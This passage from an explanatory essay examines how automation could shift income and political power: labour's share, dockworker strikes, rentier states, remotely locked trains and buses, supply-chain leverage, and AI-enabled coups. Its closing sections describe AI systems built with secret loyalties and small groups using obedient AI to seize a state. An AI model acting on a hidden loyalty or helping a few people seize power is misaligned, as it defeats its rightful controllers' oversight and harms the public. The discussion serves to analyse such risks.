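Imas has also tested whether people value human work for its own sake. In an experiment with art prints, people bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many. The increase was 21% for a print made with AI. The experiment supports the claim for art, but the result may not apply to services such as medicine or teaching.

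Trammell doubts that the relational sector will keep labour's share high. In a June 2026 discussion with Imas, hosted by Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict an automated future. This person might have expected people to have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new products, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If machines keep producing new things worth buying, spending on human services could grow every year and still shrink as a share of the total.

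Imas and Trammell disagree less than they appear to. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that it won't reach zero. Trammell agrees that it could go either way. Imas says that settling the question would require data on how much extra people would pay for a human in each kind of service, and that these data don't exist.

Few customers will pay extra to have a human pick their order from a shelf, so even if Imas is right, most warehouse and delivery workers would have to find a different kind of job. Their new customers would be disproportionately rich. The top 10% of earners accounted for nearly half of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to an analysis by the economist Mark Zandi, reported by CBS News.

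### Robots, jobs and wages so far

Early studies of industrial robots, four of which Freeman summarises, found losses for some workers but no general collapse in employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1993 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the proportion of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. Another American study found falling wages in routine jobs, mainly in production and in moving materials.

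In Germany, robots reduced wages but not total employment. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs, but factories hired fewer new workers, so young people bore much of the harm. Across 17 countries, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that industries with more robots had faster growth in productivity and wages. Low-skilled people worked fewer hours, but total employment didn't change.

The studies partly disagree because they compare different things. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers in every town benefit, so a comparison between towns can't detect that gain. The American results therefore show that places with many robots did worse than other places, but they don't show that robots made the country poorer.

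Whether automation reduces employment in an industry also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose labour makes up half the price of a delivery, and robots that cost very little halve the labour needed for each parcel. The price can then fall by 25%. To keep every worker, the company would have to deliver twice as many parcels. Each 1% cut in price would therefore have to raise sales by about 2.4%, and demand responds that strongly in few industries.

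People who lose their jobs to machines often find other work, but it can pay less. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace most of their operators. Imas says the operators found other jobs at lower pay, and worries that governments would help less in a slow decline like this than in a sudden one.

By mid-2026 there was little sign of mass unemployment from AI. In the discussion with Patel, Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was the highest ever, apart from a peak in 2000. Hiring of junior software developers had grown more slowly than before. Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed for young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. But this research is mostly about software that does office work, so it is weak evidence about driverless vans or warehouse robots.

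The record of labour's share of income is less reassuring, though harder to interpret. The share fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009, according to Freeman. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, but the share across the whole economy is lower and has risen less. Imas cites a paper that finds no long-term fall in labour's share once the accounting rules are held constant. Even where the fall is real, trade and weaker unions may explain part of it.

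### Lower prices or higher profits?

Suppose robots save a delivery company 50 cents on each of 100 million parcels, or $50 million a year. If the company has no competitors, it can leave its prices unchanged and keep all $50 million. If competition forces it to cut prices by 40 cents a parcel, its customers gain $40 million and its owners keep $10 million.

Historically, customers have gained a lot from new technology. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, not to the railways' owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

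But competition removes only profits above the ordinary return on machines. Together, owners still receive that ordinary return, which can add up to most of the economy's income. In the example with σ at 2, capital receives 63% of income even under full competition.

Lower prices help a displaced worker less than they help other people. A packer whose pay falls from $40,000 to $30,000 is worse off unless prices fall by at least 25%. If warehousing and delivery account for 10% of what the packer spends, and robots halve the cost of both, the packer's overall prices fall by only 5%. Making up the loss would require automation to lower costs in farming, construction and many other industries too.

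## Do people lose political influence when their work is no longer needed?

People who lose their jobs to machines may lose influence as well as income. Workers can strike, governments need the taxes on their wages, and rich people and officials can carry out large plans only if many others agree to help. Automation could weaken all three sources of influence and leave ordinary people with only their votes and legal rights. Some groups with little economic leverage have won or kept votes and rights, but they lived among people whose work was still needed, and there is no precedent for a society in which almost everyone's work is unnecessary.

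### The power to cut off supplies

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) traces part of the rise of mass democracy to the way coal was moved. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries sent huge amounts of energy along a few narrow routes, from mines to railways, ports and factories. The junctions needed large numbers of workers, who could slow or stop the flow. Miners were also used to making their own decisions, since they worked in pairs in separate underground chambers with little supervision. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries.

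Some of these strikes changed national policy. After two waves of coal strikes in 1889, the German Kaiser abandoned Bismarck's hard line and backed labour reforms. In March 1890, 260,000 mineworkers in England and Wales stopped work, and factories in the north nearly ran out of coal. Miners, dockers and railway workers later formed alliances that could shut down most of a country's energy supply.

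Oil gave workers less of this power. Producing it takes fewer people, who work above ground where managers can watch them, and it travels through pipelines or in tankers that can change course if one port is on strike. Columbia News quotes Mitchell's conclusion that coal helped to make modern democracy possible and oil helped to limit it. Coal gave workers an opportunity but did not guarantee democracy. China, for example, mines about half of the world's coal and is not a democracy.

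A strike by British miners in early 1974 helped to bring down a Conservative government. When well over 100,000 miners struck again in 1984, another Conservative government had built up stocks of coal and could burn more oil in power stations, and the miners gave up after a year. Energy Humanities' *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4* notes that changes in Britain's energy system had strengthened the government against them. The change in fuel supply explains only part of their defeat, because the miners were also fewer and more divided than in 1974, and most of those in Nottinghamshire kept working.

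Automation can raise or lower the power of the workers who remain. Suppose a port terminal loses $5 million a day when it stops, and its 1,000 workers earn $500 a day each. A strike costs the workers $500,000 a day in wages and costs the terminal 10 times as much. If automation cuts the workforce to 50 and all 50 are still essential, a strike costs them $25,000 a day and costs the terminal 200 times as much. But if managers can do the 50 jobs from an office in another city, the strike costs the terminal almost nothing.

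### What the dockworkers won

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, stopped container shipping there for three days in its first coastwide strike since 1977. The strikers numbered 20,000 according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* and 45,000 according to Fortune (2025). They went back to work when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, which would lift the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The two sides postponed the dispute over automation and settled it in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun.

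The union had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, The Maritime Executive reported. The contract gave it less than that:

- Employers may not install equipment that works without any human involvement. The previous contract already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, according to S&P Global (2023).
- Employers may install semi-automated cranes, but must add one job for each.
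- A worker may operate a yard crane remotely, but nobody may operate a ship-to-shore crane that way, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.
- AI may not do clerical work.
- If the two sides can't agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides.

Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the deal. Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal* that the two sides signed it on 11 March 2025 and that it runs until September 2030.

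The strike won much more on pay than on automation. At a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video, so one person can look after several cranes. The contract adds maintenance jobs there, but the terminal still needs fewer people than a traditional one. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes. The union has made this kind of bargain before. Since 1960, shippers have paid its members a royalty on container cargo to make up for the work that containers eliminated.

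The union also had political help. President Biden declined to use a 1947 law that lets presidents intervene in such strikes, and Donald Trump, who was about to succeed him, publicly backed the union against automation. Both men had reason to want dockworkers' votes, so the contract doesn't show how much the union could have won by economic pressure alone.

West Coast ports have automated further, and one terminal in Long Beach uses driverless trucks and cranes. Yet in November 2026, about 250 watchmen who check trucks and staff at the gates in Los Angeles and Long Beach, only 2% of the workers there, could threaten a large part of the ports' trade. The watchmen's employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative deal on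 21 November, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

The watchmen's power probably depended partly on the other 98% of the workers, since dockworkers often refuse to cross a picket line. If a port had no other workers, nobody could join the watchmen's strike, and cameras could replace many of the watchmen too. Labor Notes reports that employers want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes.

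Even when a few essential workers remain, they may not use their power to help anyone else. The miners of 1889 were numerous enough to make a government worry about the whole working class. Fifty technicians who maintain a robot fleet could win excellent pay by striking, but would have little reason to hold out for better schools or pensions for everyone.

### The intelligence curse

Governments also depend on workers for money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. If machines did the work, most spending on schools, roads and courts would no longer pay for itself in higher tax revenue.

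Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and owners' income at 25%. Automation then doubles national income but reduces wages by a third.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 16 |
| Tax on owners' income | 10 | 40 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 71% | 29% |

The government collects 56 instead of 34, so it can afford to treat its citizens better. But it has less to lose if it neglects them, because owners now supply 71% of its revenue. This is close to the share that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, about 75%. In rich countries, taxes on company profits averaged only 11.5% of revenue in 2022.

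Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from natural resources. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it won't run out. An oil state has to prepare for the day when its wells are empty, but a state that lives on AI never has to develop its people's skills again. It may not need people as officials or soldiers either.

The comparison with oil states is weaker in one respect, because most of them own their oil, while private companies own most robots and AI models. A government that depends on ten companies for its revenue has to keep those companies happy. It may neglect its citizens to please the companies, rather than because it is free to do as it likes. The companies would then have gained the influence that taxpayers lost, unless the government took them over.

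### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Political scientists have tested oil's effect on democracy for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for differences in income.

Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can tax lightly and spend generously, so people make fewer demands on them. These governments can also afford larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs where they would learn new skills and organise. All three could apply to an automated economy, and the third fits especially well.

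But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and a poor country with a weak state may depend on oil only because it never developed other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its dependence on oil grows, or at least fall behind similar countries without oil. They found no such pattern, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

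Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that analyzing the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments later took over the industry and started to receive the money. When Andersen and Ross analyzed the later years of Haber and Menaldo's data separately, they found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely.

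Later reviews mostly support a limited version of the resource curse. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 analysis, which pooled the results of 29 studies, found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region. Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence that it brings down established democracies is much weaker. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

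If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of oil depends on who receives the money. The same may be true of robots. A government that owns the robot fleets would resemble an oil state after the 1970s, while one that hosts foreign-owned fleets and taxes them lightly would be closer to an oil state of the 1950s.

### Why Norway may not be a good guide

Norway is the standard example of a democracy that handled oil well. It saved its oil money in a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, points out that when Norway found oil, it had long been a stable democracy, since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Today's rich democracies would also have such institutions when automation arrived.

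However, oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway still needs its teachers, engineers and shop workers, and they can strike. Its example shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not that a democracy can survive when its people's work hardly matters.

Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe examined 73 years of data on American states in *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008). States that depended more on natural resources had less competitive politics and slower growth. None became a dictatorship, but federal courts and the national constitution would have made that difficult. A democracy with automated production might likewise keep its elections while its governments became harder to vote out.

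Autocracies also vary greatly in how much they do for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had to win people over.

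Omanis gained hospitals and schools when the state hardly needed their taxes, but they didn't gain the power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that an automated autocracy would provide even these services, because a ruler can later withdraw concessions, and surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

### When the powerful need no help

A third source of influence is workers' ability to refuse to carry out plans, which means that the people who run companies and governments have to persuade them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Much of this influence leaves no record, because managers don't propose things they expect their staff to reject.

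Employees can also use this power to help the person in charge. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. If the board could have run the company with AI systems instead of those employees, it might have ignored the threat.

80,000 Hours argues that a leader with an AI workforce would no longer have to convince thousands of people that a project is at least acceptable. The same would apply inside the companies that own the machines. As they automated their own offices, power could pass from a large staff to a handful of executives. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and replacing them with machines that always obey would remove that check.

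Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) combine these concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. AI that replaces taxpayers, soldiers and clerks removes the second protection, even if nobody intends harm.

The open controls could then weaken as well. People with little income have little say over what companies produce, and unions lose their leverage. Elections continue, but whoever earns the money from AI can spend it on shaping the rules, and AI systems may supply much of the information voters rely on. Competition makes these changes hard to resist, because a country or company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind one that doesn't. The paper is mainly about humans losing influence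 to the systems themselves, but if the systems obey the people who control them, those people gain the influence that everyone else loses.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats people as onlookers, with each loss of influence leading to further losses and almost no resistance. But people who expect to lose out tend to organise. Jedlička points to English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

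Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can slow or redirect the use of AI if it sees a threat to its rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be global and permanent. That is hard to reconcile with these differences, unless competition forces every country to follow the least cautious one.

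Resistance often fails. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that the later riots increased support for parliamentary reform. In the 1831 election, English constituencies that had seen more riots within 10 km were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year, though it did not give the labourers the vote. The labourers had little bargaining power as workers, but they could still frighten people who could vote.

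The disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička's objection is strong if people respond while employers and governments still need them, but much weaker if they wait until machines have replaced them. Visible job losses would give people a reason to act early, whereas a slow fall in hiring might not. 80,000 Hours points out that many powerful people would also have reason to resist, because most of them would lose out if a much smaller group took control.

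### Who gets their way today?

If money already buys political influence, a shift of income from workers to owners would also shift influence. The best-known evidence comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

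When Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, those of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on government policy. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and 45% of those that four in five supported.

The main criticism is that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78, which makes it hard to tell which group influenced policy. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model tends to understate the middle group's influence, and noted that it explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of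 those and the middle group on 47%.

Gilens and Page accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but thought this happened because richer people wanted it too. If so, citizens could get their way less often when the two groups' interests diverge, and automation might make them diverge. For example, a manager and a packer can both benefit from a good public school, but someone who lives on dividends from robots may see little reason to pay for one.

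People at the 90th percentile are also not very rich. Most are well-paid professionals, who could lose their jobs to AI as well. The study can't show how much influence a few owners of robot fleets would have. It does suggest that people on middle incomes had limited say over particular policies even when employers and governments needed nearly everyone's work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe other ways economic concentration could lead to political concentration. Companies with large profits can lobby more, and those whose AI systems search and summarise the news also influence what voters read. If AI reduces the reward for studying, people may get less education. Educated people are more likely to vote and take part in politics, so democracy could suffer, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this an open question.

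### Votes without economic leverage

Several groups have gained or kept political influence when the economy hardly needed their work. Most pensioners no longer work, but they vote in large numbers. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to early retirement benefits in 1981, the US Senate rejected them 96 to 0. The poverty rate among older Americans fell from 35% in 1959 to around 10% by the end of the century, largely because of public pensions. But pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack. Many own their homes, and younger voters expect to be old one day.

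People with even less economic power have won rights too. In 1918 Britain stopped denying the vote to people who received poor relief. In 1977 disabled Americans, many of whom employers refused to hire, occupied a government office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed the anti-discrimination rules they wanted. Other groups supported them, including the Black Panthers, who brought hot meals.

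People can lose political rights even while their work is needed. Southern landowners in the United States depended on Black workers to grow cotton, but Southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens around 1900. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Congress restored effective voting rights in 1965, when machines were already picking most of the cotton.

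People in the civil rights movement often applied economic pressure as customers rather than as workers. Black passengers made up about three quarters of bus riders in Montgomery, Alabama, and boycotted the buses for over a year from December 1955. Displaced workers with a decent income from the state could still organise such a boycott, unless the state could cut off that income.

These cases are good evidence that votes and rights don't depend entirely on a group's economic value. They are weaker evidence about full automation, because every one of these groups had potential allies whose work was needed. For example, British paupers gained the vote through the same law as millions of working men, and pensioners have children with jobs.

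Kuwait may come closest to a country whose citizens aren't needed as workers or taxpayers. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, foreigners do most of the work in private companies, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. Since 1963 Kuwait has had an elected parliament, which often questioned ministers and blocked laws. But the emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it once more and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. No general strike followed, and a strike by Kuwaiti citizens would have left most of the private economy running.

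## Can control of machines be used to coerce people or seize a state?

A company or government that controls machines other people depend on could threaten to shut them down. Manufacturers can already disable some of the vehicles they sell, but the known cases are small. The clearest recent example of economic coercion involved magnets rather than remote locks. Seizing a state is much harder because it requires many people to cooperate. Automation could reduce the number of people needed, first in companies and later in armies.

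### Machines that somebody else can stop

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, reported this for CNN on the word of one unnamed contact, who didn't say who had locked them. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer with locking them. Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, also said a remote lock had stopped the machines, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022).

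The lock disabled the stolen machines for a while but didn't recover them. The thieves could still sell them for parts, and CNN's contact believed they had found consultants in Russia to get around the lock. The same function could also disable a paying customer's harvester. John Deere's licence also forbids farmers and independent mechanics to modify the software. Some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of it to get around limits on repair.

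For years, Impuls trains that customers in Poland had bought from the Polish company Newag stopped working, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, hired the security group Dragon Sector to find out why. The group reported that the trains' software contained hidden locks. Some took effect if GPS showed that a train had spent several days at an independent workshop, and others if a replacement part lacked an approved serial number, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024) describes a train that locks itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

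Newag denies that its software contains any such locks, and its spokesman mentioned a theory that the hackers had disrupted the software themselves. Yet when Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector for nearly 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), it stated that the hackers had not installed any modified software. If Dragon Sector is right, the locks were already in the trains and needed no outside command, so cutting the connection to the manufacturer wouldn't have helped.

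Dragon Sector unlocked trains by changing stored settings. The experts did not remove locks that depended on the program itself, because altered software would have needed a new certificate before the train could legally run. Copyright was another obstacle. The EU's highest court has ruled that the buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, but Newag argues that the experts only changed a setting and did not correct an error. Polish antitrust authorities and prosecutors took up the case, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Rollingstock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source* reports that Newag has since offered operators a free licence for the control software.

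The Norwegian transport operator Ruter, which says it runs half of the country's public transport, tested whether a manufacturer could stop an electric bus remotely. It tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, to shut out external signals. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong can reach the controls for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, and could "in theory" use this access to stop the bus. Nobody is known to have done this in Norway. The VDL bus can't receive software updates remotely.

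Yutong can't drive the buses remotely, and their cameras aren't connected to the internet, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The company says it uses the data only for maintenance and improvements. It also says remote intervention is technically impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

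Ruter found the access easy to block because the bus has only one route between the outside world and its critical systems. Ruter can close that route, or delay incoming signals and inspect updates first. It expects the next generation of buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more tightly connected. In England, workshops install Yutong's updates on site, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), a summary of a government letter. That works for a bus with a driver, but isolating a driverless van that needs frequent updates would be less convenient.

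Some factory machines can also be disabled remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML had assured officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML is the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced computer chips, so disabling these machines would have far greater consequences than disabling a bus.

### When dependence gives leverage

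In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how governments can exploit global networks, which often grow around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging service banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

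A server that updates a million robots could serve both purposes, because it collects data from the robots and sends them software. But the theory also requires that a government can compel the company that runs the hub. Norway worries about Yutong mainly because the Chinese government might give the company orders. The Norwegian transport ministry's *Høringsnotat endring i nullutslippsforskriften og forslag til veiledning* therefore assesses the risk of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation.

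A supplier can demand more if its customers would need to manage without it for longer. Suppose a retailer loses $2 million a day when its warehouse robots stop.

| How the retailer recovers | Time needed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates the robots and restores older software | 3 days | $6 million |
| Rents robots from a competitor | 30 days | $60 million |
| Installs a different system | 180 days | $360 million |

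A retailer that could recover in three days has no reason to accept a demand that costs it more than $6 million. Even the retailer that needs 180 days might refuse to pay if it thinks the supplier is bluffing. If other customers responded to a shutdown by cancelling orders worth $500 million in profit, the supplier would lose more than the retailer. A government that ordered the shutdown wouldn't bear that loss, so its threat would be easier to believe.

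Bus operators would probably be slow to replace a large Chinese fleet. European manufacturers started late on zero-emission buses and still have limited capacity, according to transport.no (2025), a Norwegian industry site. The Danish transport company Movia estimated that buying European electric buses instead of Chinese ones would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. EconoTimes reports that Yutong's sales abroad rose 22% in 2025, though most of that year had passed before Ruter published its results.

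A supplier's share of the whole fleet can understate growing dependence on it. Yutong made about 600 of the 30,000 buses in England, which is 2% of the fleet but 12% of the roughly 5,000 electric buses. Norway's national security authority has warned against relying on a single supplier. In transport.no's *Diffust fra NSM om farer ved kinesiske busser* (2025), the industry dismissed this warning as too vague to guide purchases. But even a rough rule could help, because a city that buys from three manufacturers can keep its most important routes running if one of them stops the buses it made.

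The Chinese government used the scarcity of magnets as leverage during a tariff dispute with the United States in 2025. After it began to require export licences, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. American companies had few alternatives because new mines and refineries take years to build.

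But the United States could retaliate. It held back chip-design software and parts for jet engines, and that autumn the two governments agreed to postpone further restrictions for a year. Each had something the other needed. A country that imports all its robots and exports nothing essential would be in a weaker position. Its existing robots would keep working after an export ban, which would give it some time to respond, but a remote lock could stop them the same day.

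Coercion also gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and over the next decade Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. The European Union cut Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45% in 2021 to about 15% in 2023, at great expense. Switching robot suppliers could take longer than switching gas suppliers, because a warehouse built around one company's robots may need rebuilding, while the same boiler can burn gas from any country.

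### A supplier as a security risk

Governments can also come to distrust suppliers at home. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

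Two courts ruled differently on the designations, under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

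The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that can alter a truck or robot after selling it to the military. The worry has some basis, since in 2022 Elon Musk prevented a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships by refusing a request to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea.

However, a supplier that can refuse may protect people from their own government. If officials wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, a company's refusal would at least delay them and might make the plan public. Removing the supplier's influence protects the government from the company but leaves one fewer party able to object. The dispute is partly about whether an elected government or a private company should make the final decision, and neither option spreads power very widely.

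The case also shows that governments have powers that companies lack, such as banning a supplier or prosecuting its managers. If a delivery company stopped a city's food supplies to win a tax cut, police would soon enter its offices. This is a strong reason to doubt that a domestic fleet owner could openly blackmail a state. These powers work less well against a foreign supplier, or when only the company's engineers can restart the machines.

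The law can restrain governments as well. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and the owners got their mills back.

### Is an automated company easier to seize?

Truman left the steel companies' managers in charge, and production continued. A takeover can do far more damage to a company if its staff refuse to cooperate. In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to under 1 million. Chávez won after two months and dismissed about 18,000 employees, but the company lost much of its expertise.

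If AI and robots did most of a company's work, a government that wanted to control the company would have far fewer people to win over. It might need only a few executives and control of the computers, and five people are easier to threaten or bribe than 5,000. Even if the government had a good reason to intervene, such as national security, it could end up with power that nobody inside the company could check.

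Automation could also help insiders keep an illegal plan secret. Today, dozens of engineers may see an important change to a company's software before customers receive it. In a largely automated company, one executive might be able to order the change from an AI system without telling anyone. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If only three know, it is 14%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a smaller group would usually find it easier to keep the secret.

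A company could reach this point without anyone planning to seize power, because competition pushed it to replace its staff. Regulators, investors and journalists would then have fewer employees to question, and might have to rely on logs and incident reports written by AI systems.

Automation doesn't have to reduce scrutiny. A company could use cheap AI labour to audit its managers' decisions, and keep enough people in important jobs to notice abuse. It might hire more people for a time, because each would get more done with AI. Executives also have a selfish reason to be careful, since a company that can run without its staff could also run without its executives. But these protections depend largely on choices made by the managers and executives they are supposed to restrain.

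Locks and passwords can partly replace staff as an obstacle to taking control of machines. The troops in Chechnya had the harvesters but couldn't start them, and a foreign army might have the same trouble with an automated port. A government that can arrest the people who hold the passwords, or order the supplier to cooperate, would have less trouble.

Machines also need repairs. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100,000 needs a two-hour repair every 100 days. The fleet would need 1,000 repairs a day, which would take 250 technicians working eight-hour shifts. If they all refused to work for a new controller, about 30,000 robots would be out of use after a month. Their refusal would matter, but the controller would have weeks to find replacements, and 250 people are easier to replace than the tens of thousands who might have done the robots' work by hand. Robots that repaired one another would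 further reduce the technicians' leverage.

### Could a small group take over a state?

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and a general strike cut off transport, water and electricity. Kapp had soldiers, but he couldn't run the country without civil servants and workers, and he gave up after four days.

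Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people could remove this need for support, even in established democracies. They give three reasons. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that the systems serve their official owner only until the developer wants something else. A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to gain an advantage in weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

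A system with a secret loyalty obeys someone other than its rightful controller. The Polish trains are a modest precedent if Dragon Sector's findings are correct, because the operators bought and ran them without knowing about the locks. The operators learned of the locks only after breakdowns led a workshop to hire experts. Hidden loyalties in a large AI model could be harder to find, because nobody can read its billions of trained parameters the way an expert can read a train's program.

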